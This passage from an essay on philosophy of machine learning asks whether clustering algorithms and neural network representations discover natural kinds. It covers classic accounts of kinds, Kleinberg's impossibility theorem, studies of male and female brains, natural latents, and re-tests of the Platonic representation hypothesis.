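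Some distractions are harder to spot than a random word because they look more like knowledge. When Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to each review, the probes tended to predict her opinion. The researchers expect future label-free methods to have the same difficulty, because a model can represent a character's beliefs as consistently as it represents what is true.

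## Can an algorithm discover natural kinds?

Sorting film reviews by whether someone has added "banana" or "shed" gives two sharply separated groups, but we learn nothing else about a review from its group. Philosophers call a grouping a *natural kind* if it reflects the structure of the world and not only human interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives samples of zinc as an example. Culinary vegetables and cars made in Germany are also non-arbitrary groups, but they reflect what people care about.

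Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural, so whether an algorithm can find one depends partly on whose account we use.

### Kinds that support predictions

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill remarked that white things do not form a natural kind. We can infer little else about something from learning that it is white, but if we learn that it is zinc, we can predict its density, melting point and reaction with acid.

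Suppose an algorithm groups hospital patients by their symptoms. Mill's view suggests checking whether the groups also differ in ways the algorithm had no data on, such as how patients respond to a drug. Cancer researchers do something similar when they compare survival rates between clusters of tumours.

Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that past success alone can't determine which groupings we should use for prediction. Something is *grue* if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if we expect all emeralds to be grue, we must expect those first examined in 2100 to be blue rather than green.

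Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but it needs the date only because we define it in terms of green and blue. Suppose someone grew up instead with the words grue and *bleen*, which means blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. They would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2100, and bleen otherwise", so for them green would need the date. The two vocabularies carry the same information, as do the original and turned axes for dogs and cars. The emeralds examined so far fit both vocabularies equally well.

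Goodman answered that people have already used "green" in many successful predictions. W. V. Quine appealed to similarity instead. He argued that green things seem alike to us because we inherit a sense of similarity from ancestors whose predictions were good enough to keep them alive, and that science then improves on it. An algorithm gets its sense of similarity from its designers' choices and its training data, so a network trained on human writing may inherit some of our sense of similarity.

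### Natural properties, mechanisms and stable clusters

David Lewis held that a few properties, such as mass and electric charge, are perfectly natural, and that sharing them makes things objectively alike. The more simply we can define another property in terms of these, the more natural it is. Grue is less natural than green because it needs a longer definition. This standard is hard to apply to most concepts, since nobody can define "dog" in terms of mass and charge.

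Lewis's account suits axes better than Mill's does. An axis usually measures one property that things have to different degrees, whereas the members of a kind, in Mill's sense, share many properties. So even a direction that measured whiteness perfectly would not identify one of Mill's natural kinds.

Richard Boyd proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a three-legged dog is still a dog. De Canson applies this idea to medicine in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*. A disease's symptoms, response to treatment and likely course go together because the same process in the body produces them all. On this view, a cluster of patients is a natural kind only if such a process produces the features they share.

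Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that natural kinds depend on the stability that mechanisms were supposed to provide, and that the mechanisms themselves are neither necessary nor sufficient. Having some of a kind's properties should make the others more likely, even when circumstances change. We can test this with data, for example by checking whether the patient clusters recur in other hospitals. Retraining with a new random seed is a much weaker test, because it changes the algorithm's starting point but not the patients.

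Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, shift attention from what keeps a cluster stable to how its members develop. Using nations, cancer and cell types as cases, they argue that developmental paths help explain why there are gaps between kinds.

Ingo Brigandt, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds*, thinks philosophers would learn more by studying kinds together with the human aims they serve than by choosing between theories of naturalness. For instance, grouping patients by how easily they infect others helps prevent an epidemic, and grouping them by which drug works helps doctors treat them.

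The *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) requires a classification to achieve its purpose because of how the world is, not merely because of how we think about it. John Dupré accepts many overlapping classifications as real. Calla lilies and canna lilies are lilies to a gardener, although they do not belong to the genus *Lilium*, and Dupré thinks both ways of classifying are legitimate. According to Ludwig (2023), a growing number of philosophers would rather study scientific classification without the idea of natural kinds.

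### The ugly duckling theorem

Most clustering algorithms group similar things. Satosi Watanabe proved that we can't measure similarity by counting shared properties unless we decide which properties matter.

Take three swans, A, B and C, and a duckling, D. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to pick out a group from these four birds, including the empty group and the group of all four. If every group counts as a property, A and B share exactly four properties:

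{A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}.

A and D also share four groups: {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}. Every other pair shares four too, so by this count two swans are no more alike than a swan and a duckling. With n objects there are 2ⁿ groups, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

To make the swans more alike, we have to count some properties more than others or leave some out. Anyone who records only neck length and feather colour has already left out the rest. The earlier puzzle over whether "cat plus car" counts as a feature is similar.

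The theorem rules out a neutral measure of similarity based on counting alone, but it leaves open whether some weightings are better than others. Lewis would say that natural properties deserve more weight, Quine could point to our evolved sense of similarity, and Brigandt would ask what the classification is for.

Even the choice of units can act as a weighting. Suppose we want to divide four animals into two groups.

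| Animal | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m | 10 kg |
| B | 0.9 m | 10 kg |
| C | 0.5 m | 14 kg |
| D | 0.9 m | 14 kg |

The *k-means* algorithm tries to divide points into a given number of groups, k, so that the total squared distance from each point to its group's average is as small as possible. If we enter lengths in metres, the weights differ by 4 and the lengths by 0.4, so the best division puts A with B and C with D. If we enter lengths in centimetres, the lengths differ by 40, so the best division puts A with C and B with D. If we rescale both measurements to have the same spread, the two divisions are equally good.

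### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Even if we have settled on a distance between every pair of points, there may be no ideal way to group the points. In 2002, Jon Kleinberg considered three conditions that seem reasonable for any clustering function.

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- **Richness.** Every possible division of the points is the answer for some set of distances.
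- **Consistency.** If points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

No function meets all three conditions. To see why, suppose one did, and apply it to three points. By richness, the function must put each point in its own group for some distances and put all three together for others. Suppose it keeps the points separate when the distances between them are 2, 3 and 4, and puts them together when all three distances are 1.

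If we multiply the first set of distances, 2, 3 and 4, by 0.1, we get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. By scale invariance, the points stay separate. But we can also get the same distances by starting from 1, 1 and 1, where the points form a single group, and moving them closer together. By consistency, they must stay together, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for other distances and for any number of points above one.

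Any two of the conditions are compatible. For example, *single linkage* starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose nearest points are closest together. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it violates only richness. If it stops at a fixed distance, it violates only scale invariance, and if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it violates only consistency.

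Consistency is the most doubtful of the three conditions. Suppose four points, A, B, C and D, are all at distance 1 from one another, and an algorithm puts them in a single group. If A moves very close to B, and C very close to D, while the other distances stay at 1, most people would now see two groups. Consistency requires the algorithm to still return one. Cohen-Addad and colleagues showed in 2018 that single linkage can meet a revised set of conditions in which consistency applies only when the right number of groups stays the same.

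Kleinberg's theorem also concerns how a clustering function behaves on all possible inputs, so it doesn't prevent an algorithm from finding the real groups in a particular dataset. Success depends on whether the method's inductive biases suit the data, as it does under the impossibility theorem for disentanglement.

### Watson, Sterkenburg and Mollema

The philosopher David Watson argued in 2023 that people, as well as computers, learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms or something very much like them. Given photographs of two breeds of cat and two breeds of dog, an algorithm might separate the species when set to find two groups and the breeds when set to find four. Watson considers both groupings right because they answer different questions.

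Watson rejects the stronger claim that natural kinds are whatever clustering algorithms would find under ideal conditions. Some kinds might be impossible to compute, or we might never be able to gather the data that would reveal them.

*Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) reconstructs two objections made by Tom Sterkenburg. The first is that most of the work of discovering natural kinds happens outside the algorithm. People choose the data and the distance measure beforehand, and afterwards they test whether the clusters support predictions. If those choices are good, the algorithm may return natural kinds, but much of its success is then due to the choices.

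Sterkenburg's second objection is that clustering has no clear standard of success and no theorems that guarantee success. When a method learns from labelled examples, researchers can at least test its predictions against labels it has not seen. For clustering, it is hard even to say what separates a good algorithm from an arbitrary rule for dividing up points, and Kleinberg's theorem suggests that no ideal rule exists.

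Mollema also describes Watson's answer, *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg’s Commentary* (2023). Watson argues that the choice of distance and the later checks are part of the algorithm. Supervised learning also depends on such choices, including which error to minimise, and excluding them all would leave hardly anything to call an algorithm. Watson's standards of success are that clusters should be stable and generalise to new data.

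Watson also distinguishes the claim that all clustering algorithms identify natural kinds, which is clearly false, from the claim that some algorithms identify some natural kinds. The second is much easier to defend but not very useful. In *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from the Stuttgart computing centre HLRS, the writer can only hope to be using the right algorithms. The comment also quotes Watson's intended claim, that clustering or something like it is "an essential component of any effort to identify natural kinds".

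That claim is more interesting, but the words "something like it" make it hard to test. Chemists identified many elements by breaking substances down until they could go no further. If this counts as something like clustering, it is unclear which methods of discovery would not.

Mollema argues, against Sterkenburg, that an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists approximate natural kinds, and that no theorem about algorithms can settle whether a given grouping is a natural kind, because that is an empirical question. Mollema also argues, against Watson, that everyday categories often don't match scientific ones. For example, people use the word "water" for liquids that contain much besides H₂O. Clustering might explain how people form such categories, but then it explains how we identify kinds, not *natural* kinds.

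Sterkenburg's objection about guarantees does not apply to all label-free methods, since independent component analysis has a guarantee. But that guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data arose, which supports Sterkenburg's first objection. Researchers could trust the components from the magnetic brain recordings because they already knew that heartbeats and blinks are separate processes.

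Clustering algorithms also make assumptions about kinds. K-means represents each group by the average of its members. Hierarchical methods such as single linkage produce groups within groups, like the species and genera of biology. Some philosophers think that all natural kinds must form such a hierarchy, but Dupré disagrees. *On Clustering Algorithms and Natural Kinds* (2022) proposes that data scientists and philosophers could learn from each other by comparing such assumptions.

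### Are male and female brains natural kinds?

Neuroscientists who disagree about whether there is a "male brain" and a "female brain" often disagree about what these terms should mean. Daphna Joel thinks the categories are justified only if knowing that someone has a "female brain" helps to predict other things about that brain (Medical Xpress, 2020). Her critics think it is enough that a person's sex can be predicted from their brain.

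A category can meet some of these requirements but not others. Suppose we take 100 independent measurements of each brain, and the averages for men and women differ by 0.3 standard deviations on every one. By combining all 100, a classifier could identify a person's sex about 93 percent of the time. Yet sex would explain only about 2 percent of the variance in any single measurement. Real brain measurements are not independent, but the example shows that a classifier can be accurate even when knowing a person's sex tells us little about any particular part of their brain.

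In *Analysis of Human Brain Structure*, Joel, Persico and colleagues (2018) used brain scans from 2,176 people. In one analysis, they used clustering algorithms to divide the scans into two groups without the sex labels. If the main division between brains were between male and female, two people of the same sex would land in the same cluster much more often than a man and a woman. The table gives the k-means results from the runs that separated the sexes best.

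| Data | Man and woman in same cluster | Two women | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter in 116 regions | 52% | 55% | 51% |
| Volume of 168 regions | 35% | 71% | 61% |
| Volume of 168 regions, corrected for brain size | 51% | 51% | 53% |
| Ten everyday activities | 12% | 81% | 96% |

Sex made almost no difference for grey matter. It made a difference for uncorrected volumes, but the algorithm seemed to be separating large brains from small ones. This difference nearly vanished when Joel and colleagues corrected for overall size. They also tried the method on the faces of two monkey species to check that it could find clear groups, and it separated the species perfectly.

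Whether to correct for size depends on what we want a brain type to include. If it includes size, the sexes differ substantially, although the two groups overlap. If it includes only the brain's proportions, little of the difference remains in these data. The algorithm can't make this choice, which illustrates Sterkenburg's first objection.

The everyday activities, which included boxing, golf and scrapbooking, illustrate it too. Researchers had chosen these ten activities because men and women in one culture differed so much on them, so the clusters unsurprisingly matched sex. Joel and colleagues don't regard even these clusters as two types of people, because most students had a mixture of typically male and typically female activities, and two people in the same cluster could have nearly opposite mixtures. They argue that brains are also "mosaics", and that there would be two types only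 if most individuals were consistently male-typical or consistently female-typical.

Critics reply that faces are mosaics too. A man may have a typically male jaw and a typically female nose, but it still makes sense to say that some faces look more male than others. Clustering could also miss a real division, because k-means tends to split data along the largest differences. If age changed many brain regions at once, for example, the algorithm might separate old brains from young ones and miss a smaller difference between the sexes.

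### Does accurate classification settle it?

Classifiers trained with labels separate the sexes much better. In Joel and colleagues' study, one such classifier was right about 77 percent of the time on new brains from the same Boston sample. *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?* describes a model by Chekroud and colleagues that identified sex from brain structure with 93 percent accuracy. They don't think this refutes the mosaic view, since a brain can be a mosaic and still show an overall pattern that is more common in one sex.

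In 2024, Ryali and colleagues trained a deep network to classify brains as male or female from their activity. Beautiful Minds' *Researchers are able to classify male and female brains with >90% accuracy* reports that the result held across several sessions and three groups of young adults, and that the researchers took it as evidence against a continuum between male and female brains.

Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, reply that the network misclassified 18 percent of people when tested on new samples, about the average for such studies over the previous 12 years. Ryali and colleagues also published a plot in which men and women formed completely separate clouds, but they made it from the measures that differed most between the sexes in the same sample. A network with millions of adjustable weights and only 1,500 observations can easily produce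 such a separation.

Lockhart and colleagues also object that the study didn't examine the effect of brain size, which influences both structure and activity. But size is unlikely to explain everything. *Representative scale-invariant characteristics of male and female brains in magnetic resonance images* notes that deep networks can still tell the sexes apart with high accuracy after researchers normalise for size.

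A natural kind should also support predictions in new populations. Joel and colleagues applied the Boston classifier to scans from Beijing and compared it with a classifier trained there. In one version of the test, the two had accuracies of about 75 and 73 percent and gave the same answer for 71 percent of brains. They would have agreed on about 61 percent if their mistakes had been unrelated, and on 98 percent if their mistakes had overlapped as much as possible. The agreement was significantly below 98 percent but not significantly above 61 percent. A larger sample might have shown that their mistakes overlap more than expected by chance, but the two classifiers clearly don't separate male from female brains in the same way.

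In *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, Ward (2026) argues that both sides in this debate make implausible assumptions about what a kind requires. Using theories that treat kinds as clusters of properties, Ward concludes that male and female brains are not natural kinds. Ward also warns against confusing supervised classification with scientific classification, but thinks some label-free methods might help identify natural kinds if used carefully.

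The warning seems to apply to any label. A classifier could sort the altered film reviews into "banana" and "shed" almost perfectly, which would show only that the label leaves a trace in the data. On Slater's account, the important question is whether some typically male or female features of a brain make the others much more likely. Joel and colleagues' results suggest that they don't, at least for brain structure after correcting for size. On Boyd's account, sex hormones are a plausible mechanism, but a mechanism that produces many small differences needn't produce a tight cluster.

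This conclusion may not matter much in practice. Sex could still help a doctor estimate someone's risk of a brain disease, even if there are no male and female brain types. Brigandt's approach lets us ask whether the category is useful for this purpose without first deciding whether it is a natural kind.

### Features inside neural networks

Philosophers have written less about whether the features in a network are natural. Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that image networks form abstractions somewhat as John Locke and David Hume thought people do. Layer by layer, the networks remove differences that don't matter for the task, such as an object's position or angle, until very different pictures of a chair have similar representations. This would explain how a network could learn general categories from particular examples, but those categories need not be natural kinds, as the example of chairs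 shows.

Some useful features mean nothing to people. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues changed photographs very slightly so that a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The labels would look like nonsense to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs fairly well. It must have learned from patterns that people hardly notice but that help to predict what is in a picture.

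These patterns pass a basic version of Mill's test, because they support predictions about new photographs. Buckner (2020) suggested that they could be real features of the world that are beyond human understanding, or only artefacts of how networks process images. Slater's account suggests testing the patterns on photographs from different cameras or places. If they no longer predict anything, they probably reflect how people collected the original photographs.

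A category can be natural because of how the world is, or because it suits the mind that uses it. Arora and colleagues' experiment on a language model's Texas neurons is good evidence that the model uses those neurons as a unit, and so that "Texas" is a natural category for the model. This evidence doesn't make Texas a natural kind, because people decided where its borders are.

Many of a language model's features probably reflect human categories, because the model learned from text that people wrote using them. A network trained on measurements of proteins or stars depends less on these categories, although people still chose what to measure. If such a network contained an unfamiliar feature, researchers could look for a physical process that explains it and test that explanation in new experiments.

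## Does agreement between learners show that their concepts are natural?

If several networks with different designs and training data learned the same unfamiliar feature, their agreement might itself be a reason to think that the feature reflects the world. This is an inference to the best explanation, because the simplest explanation for the agreement is that the world has the structure the feature represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state the premise behind this inference in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*: training data inherit structure from the world, and a model generalises to the extent that it learns this structure.

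Agreement between learners supports the conclusion that their concepts are natural only if we would expect less agreement if the concepts were not natural. Two students who give the same answer in an exam may both have worked it out, or they may have read the same mistake in the same textbook.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* predicts this kind of agreement. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes it as the claim that some fairly simple summaries of the world keep the information relevant for prediction, and that we should expect a wide variety of cognitive systems to converge on them.

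Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the most precise version. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same data, which has two parts, X₁ and X₂. Their models make identical predictions but may use different *latents*, which are variables inferred rather than observed. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. Their answer relies on two conditions.

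1. *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
2. *Redundancy* means that either part alone is enough to determine Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

A latent that meets both conditions is *natural*. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets them. Measuring any one region gives the temperature of the rest, and once we know the temperature, examining the molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about those in a distant one.

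The theorem assumes that both latents meet the mediation condition. Under this assumption, Alice's guarantee holds if and only if her latent is also redundant, which makes it natural.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and always gets the same answer. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Alice's two calculations are too. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

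Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent. X₁ meets the mediation condition trivially, since once we know X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too.

Real latents rarely meet the conditions exactly. If Bob's latent misses mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's misses redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, knowing Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

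Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Unless the coin is close to fair, both batches usually have the same majority, so seeing the second leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads than tails. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

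The majority result is nearly redundant, but it doesn't mediate. Even if we know both batches were mostly heads, 900 heads in one makes 900 in the other much more likely than 600. The exact bias mediates, but no batch determines it exactly. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth is a compromise. The uncertainty about the rounded bias is 3.4 bits before any flips, and one batch reduces it to about 0.3. Coarser rounding improves redundancy but worsens mediation.

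Many datasets have no natural latent. If height and weight follow a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation 0.6, weight doesn't exactly determine any property of height that varies. The only redundant latent is therefore a constant, and a constant can't explain the correlation.

The theorem also doesn't determine the axes, because any invertible recoding of a natural latent is also a natural latent. If the numbers of dogs and cars together form a natural latent for two photographs of a street, then rotating that pair of numbers by 37 degrees gives another one. To separate the dogs from the cars, we would need other data that share information about only one of them, such as a recording of barking.

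The theorem also does not show that learners use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that systems with limited capacity often will, because any other mediator must contain at least as much information.

### Does the answer depend on how we divide the world?

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner criticised an earlier version of this theory, which defined natural abstractions in terms of redundant information. One of their main objections was that the definitions depend on which variables we choose.

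Suppose two particles are both near position +10 or both near −10, with equal chance, and each has independent Gaussian jitter of variance 1. The side they are on is very nearly a natural latent, since it can be inferred from either particle and only the independent jitter remains once it is known. But we could also describe the particles by the average of their positions and the difference between them. These two numbers are independent, so the natural latent disappears.

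Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours some divisions over others, and that variables that mix distant regions make little sense. The critics were not convinced, because physicists often describe systems by a centre of mass and relative positions, which also mix distant regions. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle the dispute, since it assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on a division.

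Another objection was that information can be present but unusable. An encrypted message may determine the original text, but a reader without the key can't recover it. Similarly, Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that nobody can compute in practice. Wentworth accepted this objection and another, that the early theorems covered only infinite limits. The approximate theorem now addresses the restriction to infinite limits, but not the problem of unusable information.

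The critics also wanted more experiments. Wentworth had run some on small networks for handwritten digits, but was still mainly looking for the right definitions.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

There is much more evidence for a related claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

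"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, it found the image's 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that match. If three of the ten match on average, the score is 0.3, while unrelated representations would score about 0.01.

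Huh and colleagues found that better language models aligned more closely with vision models. But the alignment score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, and they leave open whether this counts as strong alignment. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were also more similar to each other.

They suggest that few representations work for many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. *Contrastive* learners practise telling whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, certain learners of this type end up with a representation f for which

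⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ is an inner product and P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If images and captions each recorded every event without losing anything, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the inner products. Real captions leave out a great deal, however, and images can't easily express an idea such as freedom of speech.

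### What the re-tests found

Similarity scores can rise by chance as models grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures indicate similarity between unrelated representations when there are many dimensions and few inputs. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be due to chance.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions to the images, searched again for the best pair of layers, and repeated this many times. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely reached. With this correction, the correlation between language-model capability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They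 concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections.

| Images and captions searched | Overlap of 10 neighbours | Overlap of 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
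| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they don't match. Many of the matches that remained in large collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

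Vision models still agreed well with each other in the large collections, as did language models, with overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models also held steady when the neighbourhood was always 1 percent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues therefore conclude that vision and language models share only coarse structure. They also found that recent language models that score higher on reasoning benchmarks no longer align better with vision models, although those that score higher on language benchmarks still do to some extent.

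Vision and language models may agree on more than coarse distinctions. With captions of up to 500 words, they also agreed to some extent on which images within a single category were most alike, reaching 77 to 85 percent of the level of agreement between vision models.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tested separately whether models converge beyond local neighbourhoods and whether they agree on distances. Besides neighbours, they compared *minimum spanning trees*, which connect all the points with the shortest possible total length of links. Overlap between the trees also increased with model capability, so they argue that convergence isn't only local. They then gave less weight to a shared link if the models disagreed about its length. A 10 percent difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.91 under their tolerant setting,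 but to less than 0.0001 under a stricter one. The trend weakened as the setting became stricter.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes parts of all three re-tests. About 88 percent of the tree links that the models shared joined a point to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence of global agreement. The collapse in large collections comes at least partly from holding the number of neighbours fixed, which makes the test stricter as the collection grows. Correcting the best score over many layers can remove a trend. When Shi and colleagues corrected CKA at fixed layers instead, its trend with language-model size kept its direction. It is therefore still open whether models converge on global distances, but several measures support some agreement on neighbourhoods.

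### Other reasons for agreement

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what representations converge to. Models could agree for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world.

Shuffling the captions is the right way to test whether neighbour overlap is due to chance, and the overlap passes that test. But the test doesn't show which property the models agree about. If portraits tended to have short captions and maps long ones, a vision model that grouped pictures by type could agree with a language model that grouped captions by length. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, we risk mistaking spurious correlations for a shared reality. Researchers could check for such correlations by matching the captions for length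 and similar properties, then measuring alignment again.

Shared architecture may explain some of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training is a residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics. This doesn't follow from the two numbers, because the untrained models may match only on broad properties of the inputs, like the untrained image networks described earlier, while the trained ones may match on what they have learned. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models with the same general design were closer to one another than to a fourth with a different design. But this was true only for CKA, not for neighbour overlap, and four models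 is a very small sample.

Experimenters could use simulations to test whether agreement comes from the networks' architecture or the world's structure. They could train very different networks on one simulated world, and identical networks on worlds that follow different rules. If the world's structure drives agreement, the different networks in the same world should agree more than the identical networks in different worlds.

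Training data are harder to separate from the world, because networks learn about the world only through data. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that models were more alike when their datasets or tasks overlapped, and most alike when both did. A realist would expect this too. A better test of whether agreement comes from the data or the world is to use datasets that share no examples and come from different instruments, such as two telescopes that survey the same galaxies at different wavelengths. If agreement disappears, it probably came from the shared examples or from how people collected them. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) works towards the type of result that would prove that learners with similar data must agree. Such a proof would not show that their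 concepts are natural, because it would also apply to data that were all misleading in the same way.

Human language could also produce agreement without any shared examples. Photographs show what people thought worth photographing, and many vision models learn from labels that people chose. In Huh and colleagues' experiments, the vision models trained on captions aligned best with language models. They also arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and got roughly the same layout as from text and from human perception. This result seems to avoid language, but ordinary cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three matching types of receptor. A stronger test would use infrared cameras, or sensor data that nobody has described in words.

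Brains are useful for comparison because they are built differently from artificial networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from the Platonic hypothesis: larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that handle several types of input should all match brain activity better. If they did, shared architecture would be unlikely to explain the match. Shared language could still explain it when the brain recordings come from people reading sentences, so recordings from animals would be a better control.

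Researchers also influence which models exist. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit current hardware. The learners we can compare are therefore not a random sample of possible minds.

### Agreement on geometry and agreement on axes

Like most similarity measures, Huh and colleagues' score ignores rotation, so even a perfect 1 wouldn't show that two networks had the same axes. The idealised proof has the same limitation, because it fixes the inner products but not the coordinates. The rotation tests described earlier do measure agreement on axes, and in language models the native axes had only a small advantage.

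Two networks that agree on every coordinate also agree on all distances, and two that agree on all distances also agree on neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. Agreement on neighbours is therefore the weakest of the three, and it is also the best-supported kind of agreement between vision and language models.

Shared neighbours are better evidence about groups than about properties. If many different networks placed samples of zinc close together and far from other metals, that would be some reason to think that zinc is a natural kind. It would not show that any of the networks had an axis for density or melting point. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) also points out that people might not understand a group even if every network shared it.
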